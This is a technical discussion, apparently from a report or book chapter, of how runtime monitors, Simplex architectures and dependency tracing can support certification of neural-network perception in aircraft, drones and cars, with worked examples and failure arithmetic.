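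Good test results for a runway detector in clear daylight might support using it in clear daylight, provided that an assured component can detect those conditions. Such results are probably most useful for assessing the missing-answer failure, because testers can count how often the monitor withdraws the network's answer. A low count supports the claim that go-arounds will be rare. Unnoticed errors are much harder to count because nothing reveals them in flight.

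Even within Hook and colleagues' work, monitors took their inputs from different sources. Their proposed monitor for light aircraft reads the aircraft's state sensors and the autopilot's commands. In their first tests on a small drone, they deliberately gave the autopilot unreliable position data, and the monitor checked the same data for sudden changes between frames. When a change exceeded a preset limit, control went to a human pilot. The monitor tripped several times per flight, so often that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The tests showed that switching works when position data fail abruptly, but this monitor would have missed a steady error like the one in haze.

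### Two level D networks under a level C monitor

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete published example of level reduction for perception networks. The system it describes reads airport signs through a forward-facing camera. It can warn the crew or brake automatically if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, and the paper assigns level C to this use.

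Two networks detect signs in parallel. One is a YOLOv2 detector, built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector, built in Python and trained on images from X-Plane. Different people developed them, and the requirements also call for different hardware. Both networks are at level D, and the monitor is at level C. This resembles ARP4754A's second option, which permits two independent members at level D for a major failure.

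The monitor compares the type of sign that each network reports and the box that each draws around it. It measures agreement between the boxes as

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area covered by either box

and passes on the first network's answer if the sign types match and the IoU is at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.32 when they overlap by just under half, so this is a loose test of position. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. They do not report how often both networks make the same mistake, which is the figure that would show how much protection the comparison gives.

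Level D matters here because many of the objectives that are hard to meet with neural networks apply only at level C and above. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that apply at C but not at D, including those on low-level requirements and structural coverage. They count 14 as met directly, four as covered by tests on the network models instead of the final executable code, and five as justified by the architecture.

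The 14 depend on a generous interpretation that treats the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained networks as low-level ones. The five are also slightly overstated, because the paper's list of objectives uses the architecture to justify only four of them: identifying derived requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering those requirements with tests, and covering the code's statements. The fifth is an analysis of how data and control pass between parts of the software. The paper says that traditional methods would work for this analysis and that the study left it out.

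The monitor gets all its information from the two networks, which use the same camera. Their different training data and designs make them less likely to share a learned mistake. But if glare or snow makes one sign look like another, both may give the same wrong answer, and the monitor will pass it on. An authority that accepts the level C claim is therefore relying on an argument that the networks will fail differently, without an independent measurement of the sign.

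Such an architecture may still suit some drones. Torens and colleagues report that EASA has proposed level C for functions whose failure would directly cause loss of control in one medium-risk category of drone operation. An applicant in that category starts from C instead of A, which makes level D attainable for the network.

### A network with a table of its own mistakes

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) seeks much more credit for a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network takes a description of an encounter, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, and recommends a manoeuvre. It replaces a table of correct recommendations that is too large for current avionics. Even a heavily reduced version of the full system's horizontal table needs over 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

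A safety net corrects the network wherever it is known to be wrong. The developers train the network on every entry in the table, then run it on the same entries and compare its recommendations with the correct ones. They store each case it gets wrong, with the correct recommendation, in a separate small lookup table. In flight, a check module searches this small table first and returns the stored recommendation if there is one. Otherwise, the system uses the network's output.

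Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that recommends turns and one that recommends climbs and descents:

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Encounter states per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| States the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size, including lookup table | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

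For climbs and descents, the lookup table must hold roughly 800,000 corrections and takes up over 99 per cent of the space. On a workstation, both systems responded in under a tenth of a millisecond, well within the one-second update cycle.

The combined system is correct at every listed state, and Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's proposed learning-assurance objectives. One objective requires a bound on how much worse a network may perform on inputs outside its training data. Here the training data include every permitted input, so the gap is zero. A poor network would also satisfy the objectives, but it would need a larger lookup table to correct its errors. The credit therefore comes from the exhaustive comparison, and the network's accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs.

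The guarantee is limited because real encounters fall between the listed states. The software rounds each encounter to the nearest state, and the turning system has only 41 bearings for the full circle. Another group's earlier safety net used formal verification to cover continuous regions, but for a narrower set of encounters. The 2026 systems are also much simpler than the operational ones. For instance, the turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

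The check module reads the same encounter data as the network and does not need the network's output. This works because the original lookup table gives the right answer for every state. It offers no protection if the surveillance data put the other aircraft in the wrong place, because the network and the table would both respond to that false position.

A runway detector has no such table. The alignment network that Paul and colleagues studied receives an image of only 8 by 16 grey pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, compared with about 36 million states in the larger of the two collision-avoidance systems. Even if a computer could list them all, the developers would still need another source for the correct answers, because an image does not come with the aircraft's true position.

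## Tracing what the monitor's inputs depend on

A monitor can receive a perception network's output to check it, which ASTM F3269 allows, or to use it as evidence about the world, which is circular if the monitor's job is to catch the network's errors. A block diagram does not distinguish these uses, because both appear as an arrow from the network through the input manager to the monitor.

### Checking the output and relying on it

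Suppose the cargo drone is 2,300 metres from its touchdown point and the network, in haze, estimates the distance as 2,000 metres. On a three-degree glide path, the drone should be about 121 metres above the runway. Because it follows this estimate, it is at 105 metres, the right height for 2,000 metres.

Suppose the network estimates that a drone is 2,000 metres from the runway. One monitor checks this figure against a distance of 2,300 metres, which it calculates from satellite navigation and the runway's surveyed coordinates. A larger error in the network's figure would make the mismatch easier to detect. Another monitor uses the network's figure to calculate that the drone should be at a height of 105 metres, which matches the altimeter reading. This monitor cannot detect errors in the network's figure, because they shift the expected height and the drone's actual height by the same amount.

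ASTM describes the monitor's inputs as the minimum set of assured data the monitor needs. A reviewer can therefore reasonably ask what each input is for, and the applicant should note beside each one whether the monitor checks it or relies on it.

The underlying rule, which predates the standard, is that a critical service may use less critical components but must not depend on them. Ding and Sha (2005) argue in *Dependency algebra* that otherwise a minor fault can travel along hidden chains of dependency and bring down the system. According to slides from a University of Illinois course, component A depends on B if A's service is correct only when B is correct, and A uses B without depending on it if A can still do its critical job despite all of B's faults.

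The word "all" makes this test demanding. For the drone, the monitor must still give the right result when the network reports the most misleading distance it could. The monitor with satellite navigation would pass, but the one with only an altimeter would not.

Some of the network's outputs are clearly acceptable as inputs to the monitor. If the network reports that it cannot find the runway, the monitor can treat this as an extra reason to go around. A false report would cause an unnecessary go-around, but it could not hide an error that another check would have caught. The dangerous outputs are those that can stop the monitor from intervening.

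### Why commands are easier to check than measurements

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* starts with a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified program can check in one pass whether the resulting list is in order and, if it is not, hand the job to a slow, verified sorting program. Flight commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Simplex instead checks only the state that the command would produce. Sha's aviation example is a level C guidance system that steers a level A autopilot.

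That works for a network that flies the aircraft, because instruments measure the state independently of the network. A bad command may roll the aircraft too far, but it does not make the gyroscopes less accurate.

A perception network's output is a measurement. TaxiNet, for example, is a 24-layer network that takes a picture of a taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the aircraft's state with the same two quantities and uses a maximum distance from the centreline in its safety analysis. An analyst can assume any true distance, but a monitor on a real taxiway needs a measured one, and the easiest source is TaxiNet.

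A perception monitor has few other sources of input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, explains that conventional monitors infer a system's state from redundant observations, which is difficult in computer vision, where deep networks have no straightforward alternative. Fenn and colleagues find the same circularity in designs that vary a safety margin with the operating situation. Identifying the situation is generally a perception problem, so these designs depend on perception that has already been assured.

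A complex function's type of output does not reliably show whether its monitor has this problem. The drone's complex function outputs steering commands, so it looks like a flight control system. Gyroscopes can show whether those commands will overturn the drone, but not whether there is a runway underneath it. The same monitor can therefore be sound for loss of control but circular for landing short, so the applicant has to trace its inputs separately for each hazard.

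### Drawing the graph

An applicant can do the tracing in five steps:

1. Fix the boundary of the complex function, so that everyone agrees which parts are unassured.
2. Draw every function that handles the data and every output it produces, with arrows from each function to its outputs and from each output to the functions that read it.
3. Extend the drawing back to the sensors, calibration values and databases, and to the images that the developers used for training.
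4. Start at the monitor's decision, follow the arrows backwards and list everything that can affect it. Then make a similar list for the network's output.
5. For each item on both lists, describe a fault that would mislead the network and work out whether the monitor would still catch the resulting error.

The choice of boundary affects how much software needs a high assurance level. Fenn and colleagues consider putting only the learned model inside it, in which case the software before or after the model may need the same level as the monitor. On the drone, level A software might then compute a position from the runway's corners. If the corners were wrong, the position would be wrong too, even if the software had no errors. Moving the boundary changes who must assure what, but it does not remove any path. The input manager removes a path only if one of its checks can catch the error in question.

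Where the assured components need level A, Fenn and colleagues also require assurance that no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail. They think independence, partitioning or isolation may achieve this. Partitioning stops the network's software from overwriting the monitor's memory or using up its processor time. But it cannot stop a wrong runway position, which arrives as a well-formed number through a permitted interface. The applicant needs the graph to deal with that kind of failure.

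*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) provides a convenient notation for the drawing. It represents a perception system as a directed graph with separate nodes for modules and outputs. In the simplest example, a lidar detector and a camera detector each produce a list of obstacles, and a third module merges the lists. Modules and outputs have separate nodes because engineers can rarely measure whether a module is failing, but they can test whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs. The number of faults these tests can pinpoint depends on how much redundancy the system has, and the drone has none for the runway's position.

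These graphs include only modules that run on the vehicle, so the applicant has to add the training images by hand. The images matter because a monitor may contain a learned part. If that part and the network were trained on the same images, a gap in those images can affect both, even though no data pass between them in flight.

Some dependencies are hard to find because no one person knows the whole system. Ding and Sha observe that several teams often develop a real-time system at once, and each team typically knows only the dependencies of its own components. The drone's navigation computer might broadcast a value called "runway position" without recording that it came from the camera. The monitor's developers could then use that value without knowing its source.

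The tracing also has to continue past the monitor to whatever acts on its alarm. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel, and the one in charge could no longer send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. The alarm therefore depended on the system having already recognised the failure of the computers that the monitor was meant to back up.

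Four possible inputs for the drone's monitor show what the tracing can find:

| Monitor input | What it shares with the network | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Runway position from the navigation computer | Everything, including the network | Any steady error in the position |
| Haze check on the prepared image | Camera, cropping and scaling | Haze in a part of the image that the software cropped out |
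| Second runway detector | Camera and training images | A kind of haze missing from those images |
| Height from a radar altimeter | Nothing in the perception chain | A wrong distance to the runway |

The altimeter shares nothing with the network, but height alone does not give the distance to the runway. An independent input must also contain information about the error the monitor is supposed to catch.

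### When a monitor may use a learned output

Once the graph is complete, the applicant must decide which paths are acceptable. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) give formal conditions for this in *Synergistic Simplex*. They study a car driven by a learned layer, with a verifiable safety layer that brakes for obstacles the learned layer misses. The safety layer finds obstacles with a lidar detector from their earlier design, Perception Simplex. They interpret DO-178C and the automotive standard ISO 26262 as prohibiting the safety layer from using unverifiable learned outputs, and they look for cases where it could use them without weakening its safety guarantee.

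The model represents each function as a node that is either faulty or not. A fault can spread along an arrow from one node to another with some probability. The graph has no loops, and all paths end at a single node A, such as the planner. The safety layer's detector, D_S, compensates for faults in the learned obstacle detector, D_M. Perception Simplex guarantees that a fault in D_M alone never reaches A, assuming that D_S is never faulty. Synergistic Simplex has to drop that assumption because its D_S receives learned data.

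Bansal and colleagues classify every other learned function by its position relative to D_M:

- **Independent:** no directed path connects the function and D_M in either direction.
- **Upstream:** a directed path leads from the function to D_M.
- **Downstream:** a directed path leads from D_M to the function.

Their independent function is a lane detector, B. The safety layer uses its output to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. Let f₁ be the probability that a fault in B reaches A directly, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected fault in D_M reaches A, and f₃ the probability that a fault in B corrupts D_S. The probability that A fails is then:

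| Faulty functions | Learned layer alone | Safety layer that does not use B | Safety layer that uses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_M | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| B | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| B and D_M | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The first row shows the guarantee, which still holds because a working lane detector has no fault to pass on. The last row shows the drawback, which is that a fault in B can reach A directly, or it can corrupt D_S and let the fault in D_M through. The subtracted term avoids double-counting cases where both happen.

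With invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, the three entries in the last row are 0.55, 0.10 and 0.28. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃. If a lane fault always corrupts the safety layer, f₃ is 1, and the car is no safer against this double fault than it would be without one.

An upstream function is a node E that feeds D_M, for example by preparing its images. Perception Simplex guarantees that faults in E and D_M do not reach A, even when both occur. If D_S also reads E's output, a fault in E can corrupt both detectors, and the probability that A fails when E and D_M are faulty rises from 0 to f₂f₃, where f₃ is now the probability that E's fault corrupts D_S. The guarantee then fails whenever f₂ and f₃ are both above zero, so Perception Simplex prohibits D_S from using E's output.

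They also exclude downstream functions, but do not prove that using them is unsafe. An arrow from a downstream function back to D_S would create a loop, and their model covers only a single cycle without loops. Analysing such a loop would need a model that includes time, which they leave to future work.

The drone is an example of this open case, because the calculation that supplies its runway position is downstream of the network. But if the monitor sends its decision only to the switch, the drone's graph has no loop within a single cycle, and the reasoning for upstream functions also applies here. A network error gets through with probability f₂f₃, where f₃ is now the probability that the error also causes the monitor to miss it. f₃ may be close to 0 for a sudden jump between frames, but it is 1 for a steady error of 300 metres, which therefore gets through with probability f₂, the same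 as with no monitor.

The model leaves out false alarms, so a faulty D_S causes no harm in the model if D_M is healthy. On the drone, a false alarm could cause a crash by triggering a go-around 200 metres from touchdown, below the point where the go-around works.

### What the driving simulator showed

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane-detector arrangement in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and experiment. To simulate the learned driver failing to notice a parked obstacle, they replayed the controls it had used on an empty road. The obstacle was in the car's lane in one experiment, and in the other it was in a neighbouring lane, close enough to look threatening.

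| | Collisions, own lane | Routes completed, own lane | Collisions, neighbouring lane | Routes completed, neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information added | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex braked to a stop for most obstacles in the neighbouring lane. With lane information, the safety layer usually only released the throttle and let the car continue. The runs were few, but they show a clear benefit from borrowing the lane output.

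The risk of using lane information in the safety layer remains unmeasured. Bansal and colleagues assumed that lane detection was correct and that no sensor failed, and they ran every test in clear daylight with no traffic. Lane information makes the safety layer less cautious, so if a lane error placed an obstacle from the car's own lane in the next one, the safety layer might release the throttle when it needed to brake. Test runs with that fault would have shown how large f₃ is.

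They also tested communication in the opposite direction, using the nuPlan simulator. When the safety layer rejected a planned action, it sent obstacle locations to the learned planner, which could propose a new action for the safety layer to check. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. This kind of link is easier to defend in a certification case because it gives the network better information without adding a path from the network to the monitor's evidence.

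### Independence with a shared camera

In these theorems, two functions count as independent if neither feeds the other, even when both read the same sensor. Bansal and colleagues say that their lane and obstacle detectors use the same sensor inputs. Their learned driver, TransFuser++, is a single end-to-end model that produces both outputs from the same camera images and lidar data.

The definition would also allow the two functions to share a backbone, the early layers of a network that extract features for several later parts. Whether the functions count as independent depends on how finely the designer draws the graph. If the lane detector and the obstacle detector are two boxes with no arrow between them, they count as independent. If the designer draws the backbone as a third box, it is upstream of the obstacle detector and has a path through the lane detector to the safety layer. A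 fault in the backbone can corrupt both sides, which is the reason for prohibiting upstream use.

An applicant should therefore use a stricter test, which step 4 of the tracing supports. The borrowed function and the network should have no path connecting them and no common ancestor, meaning nothing further back in the graph whose fault could cause errors in both. If they have a common ancestor, the applicant must show that some other check would catch the fault. Software that prepares sensor data is easy to overlook as a common ancestor. Littlewood and Rushby mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in angle-of-attack readings. The aircraft's flight controls used diverse software, but the spike filter had no diverse backup.

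Bansal and colleagues defend their assumption of correct lane detection by comparing it with the usual assumption that the brakes work. A car with faulty lane detection may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does, so they see no new kind of failure in relying on it. The comparison is fair for the theorem but does not help much with certification. Designers can assume that the brakes work because there is already evidence that they do. A learned lane detector, or a second network on the drone that identifies which runway is ahead, would need evidence at the level that the monitor's function requires. Without that evidence, the theorem shows only that the monitor is safe when an unassured network is correct.

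### The arithmetic of shared failures

A small shared cause can cancel most of a monitor's benefit. Suppose the drone's network makes a dangerous error in 1 landing in 10,000, and the monitor misses 1 error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, an undetected dangerous error occurs in 1 landing in 10 million.

Now suppose that some fraction s of the network's errors also blind the monitor, because both depend on the same thing. The monitor misses all of those errors and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so

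rate of undetected errors = e × [s + (1 − s) × m]

where e is the network's rate of dangerous errors and m is the monitor's miss rate for the errors that do not blind it. These figures are illustrative:

| Share of errors that also blind the monitor | Undetected dangerous errors |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million landings |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
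| All | 1 in 10,000 |

If 10 per cent of dangerous errors also blind the monitor, undetected errors are about 100 times as common as the simple multiplication suggests. If every error blinds the monitor, the monitor adds nothing. At 10 per cent, cutting the monitor's independent miss rate, m, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces undetected errors by less than 1 per cent, because nearly all of them come from the shared cause. To stay within a factor of two of the independent figure, the share of dangerous errors that also blind the monitor, s, has to be no larger than about m, which is 1 in 1,000 here.

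Developing two channels separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others for any design. When one channel fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore generally fail together more often than once in a million demands.

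For a monitored system, they propose an upper bound that keeps the shared part separate:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

M₁ is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that the monitored channel and the monitor share, such as sensors. F_A is the monitored channel's failure rate from all other causes. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning it has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. In the example with 10 per cent shared errors, M₁ is 1 in 100,000 landings, and no improvement to the monitor can bring the bound below that.

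Littlewood and Rushby expect M₁ to be much smaller than F_A, in which case even a modest claim about the monitor greatly reduces the risk. That expectation is reasonable for a simple monitor with good sensors. But for the drone's original monitor, when the error in the runway position is steady, M₁ includes every failure and F_A is zero.

P_B1 is also different from a miss rate. Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor perfect if it never fails to detect a violation of the property its designers chose. They treat how well that property matches the real event as a separate question of reliability, which designers have to measure. The drone's monitor could be perfect by this definition because it checks the calculated position correctly, yet miss the haze error every time. Formal verification of the monitor's software can support a low P_B1, but it does not affect M₁.

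An applicant can use the lists from the tracing to estimate s by sorting the network's known dangerous errors by cause and counting those whose causes appear on both lists. If 10 of 100 known errors come from haze, and haze also misleads the monitor, 10 per cent is a reasonable starting figure. The applicant should treat it as a low estimate, since the tests may not have found every shared cause.

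### Situations that a monitor cannot tell apart

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that when a safe course and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, any monitor limited to those measurements must either interrupt the safe course or miss the unsafe one, however much computing power it has. On the drone, a correct approach from 2,000 metres and a hazy approach from 2,300 metres can both give the monitor a distance of 2,000 metres and a height of 105 metres, so it must order a go-around for both or for neither.

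Giving the monitor the camera image as well as the network's output would help it catch some errors. A different algorithm might notice signs of haze in the image, or a visible runway edge that the network has misplaced. Fenn and colleagues report the view of Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) that monitors should use the same input channels as the main system to build their own model of the surroundings, because the main system will surely have better perception than any separate monitor. Fenn and colleagues leave to future work whether that design is suitable for aviation.

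No algorithm can recover a camera's distance from a runway using only the positions of the runway's four corners in the image. The corners of a runway 30 metres wide and 1 kilometre long, seen from 2 kilometres away, appear in exactly the same places as those of a runway 60 metres wide and 2 kilometres long, seen from 4 kilometres away and twice the height. So the drone also has to know the runway's size, which usually comes from a database. If the database entry is wrong, a monitor that uses the same entry will repeat the error.

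Before choosing an algorithm for the monitor, the designer should therefore identify, for each dangerous error, which of the monitor's inputs would have a different value if the error were present. To detect the steady error in haze, the drone's monitor needs at least one input that changes when the runway is 300 metres farther away than the network reports.

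## Giving the monitor a separate source of evidence

A designer can give the monitor separate evidence by measuring the aircraft's position with instruments independent of the network, by adding a simpler detector on a second sensor, or by comparing the network's answer with an independent measurement. The perception software can also pass on the raw sensor readings behind its answer, in a form that a small program can check. Each of these methods requires more equipment, causes false alarms or limits where the aircraft may fly.

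### Watching the aircraft instead of the network

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. The system therefore did not have to examine the pilot. Under the main requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, the system projects the path a recovery would take and starts the recovery when that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. It ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

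The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* describes software that looks up the elevation at each point on the predicted path and also scans the area around it, because the aircraft's position is uncertain. Poorer navigation widens that area and makes it more likely to include a hill that the aircraft would not have hit.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in autumn 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force fielded the system on F-16 Block 40/50 aircraft in 2014. An official AFRL article credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. The saves are strong evidence that the method works when the unassured function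 is a pilot, but they do not give a miss rate, because the count leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that enforced limits on altitude, g-forces and position on a modified F-16. The software gradually blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the limits held even when the pilot tried to break them. The pilot's actions could not corrupt the measurements that the software relied on.

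False alarms are the main drawback. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA software tuned for light aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when they ran it on recorded tracks from over 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control when no recovery was needed on more than 30 per cent of them, especially near airports.

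Aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose when they land, so a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) has to limit its interventions near runways, which is where a runway detector operates. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* names "Do No Harm" as the most important requirement for such a system, and a monitor that often interrupted safe landings would be unlikely to meet it.

Terrain data alone would not stop the cargo drone from landing short either. If the land before the runway is flat, the ground 300 metres short of it is at runway height, so a check against a terrain database would not flag a landing there. The monitor also needs the runway's surveyed coordinates. With those and satellite navigation, it can calculate the approach corridor without the network. At its threshold of 8 metres below the glide path, it would detect any error of more than about 150 metres (8 ÷ tan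 3°) in the runway's distance, including the 300-metre error in haze.

The applicant then has to assure the satellite receiver and the runway database to the same level as the monitor. The drone can also land only at surveyed runways, so it cannot use the network for an emergency landing in a field.

### A simpler detector on a second sensor

Some hazards, such as a vehicle parked on a runway, can't be found in a database, so the monitor has to detect them itself. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out the minimum that such a monitor needs to detect. They reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under autonomous control for which investigators had published reports. In each, the software failed to detect something in the car's path or ignored it. To avoid hitting an obstacle, the software must detect that the space is occupied and measure how far away it is, but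 it does not need to distinguish a lorry from a wall.

To answer that smaller question, their safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. The algorithm works up each vertical column of laser returns, calculating the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. When it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

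Because this is plain geometry, engineers can calculate in advance which obstacles the algorithm must detect. If two neighbouring beams land on an upright surface, the slope between them is 90 degrees and detection is certain. Whether two beams land on it depends on the obstacle's height and distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) plots the smallest detectable height at each distance. The curve is jagged, because the lidar has a limited number of beams, so the paper draws a straight line that never falls below it. The line gives the detectability condition

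y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm always detects an obstacle that satisfies this condition, provided that several assumptions hold.

The condition leads to a safe speed. Suppose that a regulation sets the minimum height of obstacle that a car must detect. The line then gives the greatest distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves the stopping distance D. A car at speed v travels vL during the system's delay L, and v²/2a while braking at a deceleration of a. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives

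v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. These figures imply that the guarantee for that obstacle reaches only about 21 metres, although the lidar's range in clear air is 100 metres.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze further cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, with a range of 10 metres, the formula gives a safe speed of about 12 m/s. In dense fog the range would be 1 metre and the guarantee would no longer hold, because it requires a laser return from the ground in front of the obstacle, and the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 metres away. The monitor therefore needs an assured measurement of visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work. An applicant who adds lidar because haze misleads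 the camera should address this problem first.

Bansal and colleagues' test on real data supports the geometry in good conditions. In 16 clear-weather driving scenes recorded by Waymo, 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a collision risk. Automatic scoring counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the algorithm had split in two, leaving no misses. A certification authority would want someone else to repeat that inspection. Bansal and colleagues also ran simulations in which they deleted obstacles from the main detector's output. Below the safe speed, the car did as well as one that braked immediately. The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not cover an aircraft taxiing across the drone's path.

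*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the method to air taxis. It has to add a condition that, within a known range, a missing laser return means the beam met nothing solid. Unlike on a road, most beams in the air hit nothing, so the monitor has to interpret missing returns, and a pulse lost in fog looks the same as one sent into a clear sky.

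Such a lidar could check that the drone's landing area is clear, but it would not help locate the runway. Its range is only 100 metres, so it would also detect a problem far too late for a go-around, which must begin at least 300 metres from touchdown. The drone would need a different second sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to reflectors beside the runway.

### Cross-checking a broadcast position

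Many aircraft broadcast their own position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). Torens and colleagues explain that these data are precise but lack the integrity to support decisions alone. A faulty transmitter or an attacker can send a false position. Aviation already has a rule for using such data, and the researchers built their traffic-avoidance monitor around it.

RTCA's standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365B, therefore requires validation. A system may give cautions about an unvalidated aircraft, but it may issue warnings or manoeuvre automatically only against a validated one. To validate a broadcast, it compares the position with active surveillance, a sensor that sends a radio query to the other aircraft and times the reply. This invented encounter passes:

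| | Broadcast | Active surveillance | Difference | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 5.00 nautical miles | 5.15 nautical miles | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bearing | 30° | 48° | 18° | 45°, beyond 1 nautical mile |
| Altitude | 3,000 ft | 3,100 ft | 100 ft | 200 ft |
| Time of measurement | 10.0 s | 10.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 s |

If the broadcast range were 5.60 nautical miles, the difference would be 0.45 nautical miles and the aircraft would lose its validated status. The system has to repeat the check every 10 seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing at 600 knots, the highest closing speed assumed in the rule, get about 1.7 nautical miles closer to each other.

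The range limit comes from an error budget, which an applicant can copy for other sensors. The budget allows 185 metres for each aircraft's position error, 69 for the active sensor's range, 77 and 185 for delays in the two positions, and 145 for other processing. If these errors are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined error of 367 metres, or 0.2 nautical miles. The limit of 0.25 nautical miles leaves a margin of roughly 100 metres.

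The other two comparisons, altitude and bearing, are weaker than they look. Active surveillance takes altitude from the other aircraft's reply rather than measuring it. That altitude normally comes from the same altimeter that supplies the broadcast, so a faulty altimeter makes both figures wrong. The 45-degree limit on bearing is also very loose. At 5 nautical miles, a broadcast position could be 3.7 nautical miles off to the side and still pass on range and bearing.

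The rule also lists tighter limits on bearing error, such as 2.4 degrees beyond 5 nautical miles, which follow from the position-error budget. But Torens and colleagues' sample specification for these limits takes only the broadcast and the aircraft's own position as inputs. It calculates an expected bearing error from the broadcast range without using the bearing that active surveillance measured, so it uses only one of the two sources the rule requires. The sample is meant to illustrate a programming language, but a reviewer should look for this mistake in any real cross-check.

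On the drone, the monitor could compare the network's distance to the runway with the distance calculated from satellite navigation and surveyed coordinates. Suppose the network's ordinary error is 60 metres, satellite navigation adds 10, the survey 2 and delays 6. The combined error is about 61 metres, so a limit of 100 metres seems reasonable. The 300-metre error would exceed this limit on the first image, before the drone had started to follow it. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's state would not raise an alarm until the drone was 8 metres low. However, the earlier warning requires the monitor to use the network's output, so the applicant has to show that this output can raise an alarm but never suppress one.

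### Evidence that a small program can check

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can be good enough for a driverless car. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of normal conditions), and argue that a simple detector cannot be all three. In snow, a lidar monitor that reacts to scattered nearby reflections will brake for snowflakes, and one that ignores them may miss a motorcycle. An algorithm that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is hard to verify.

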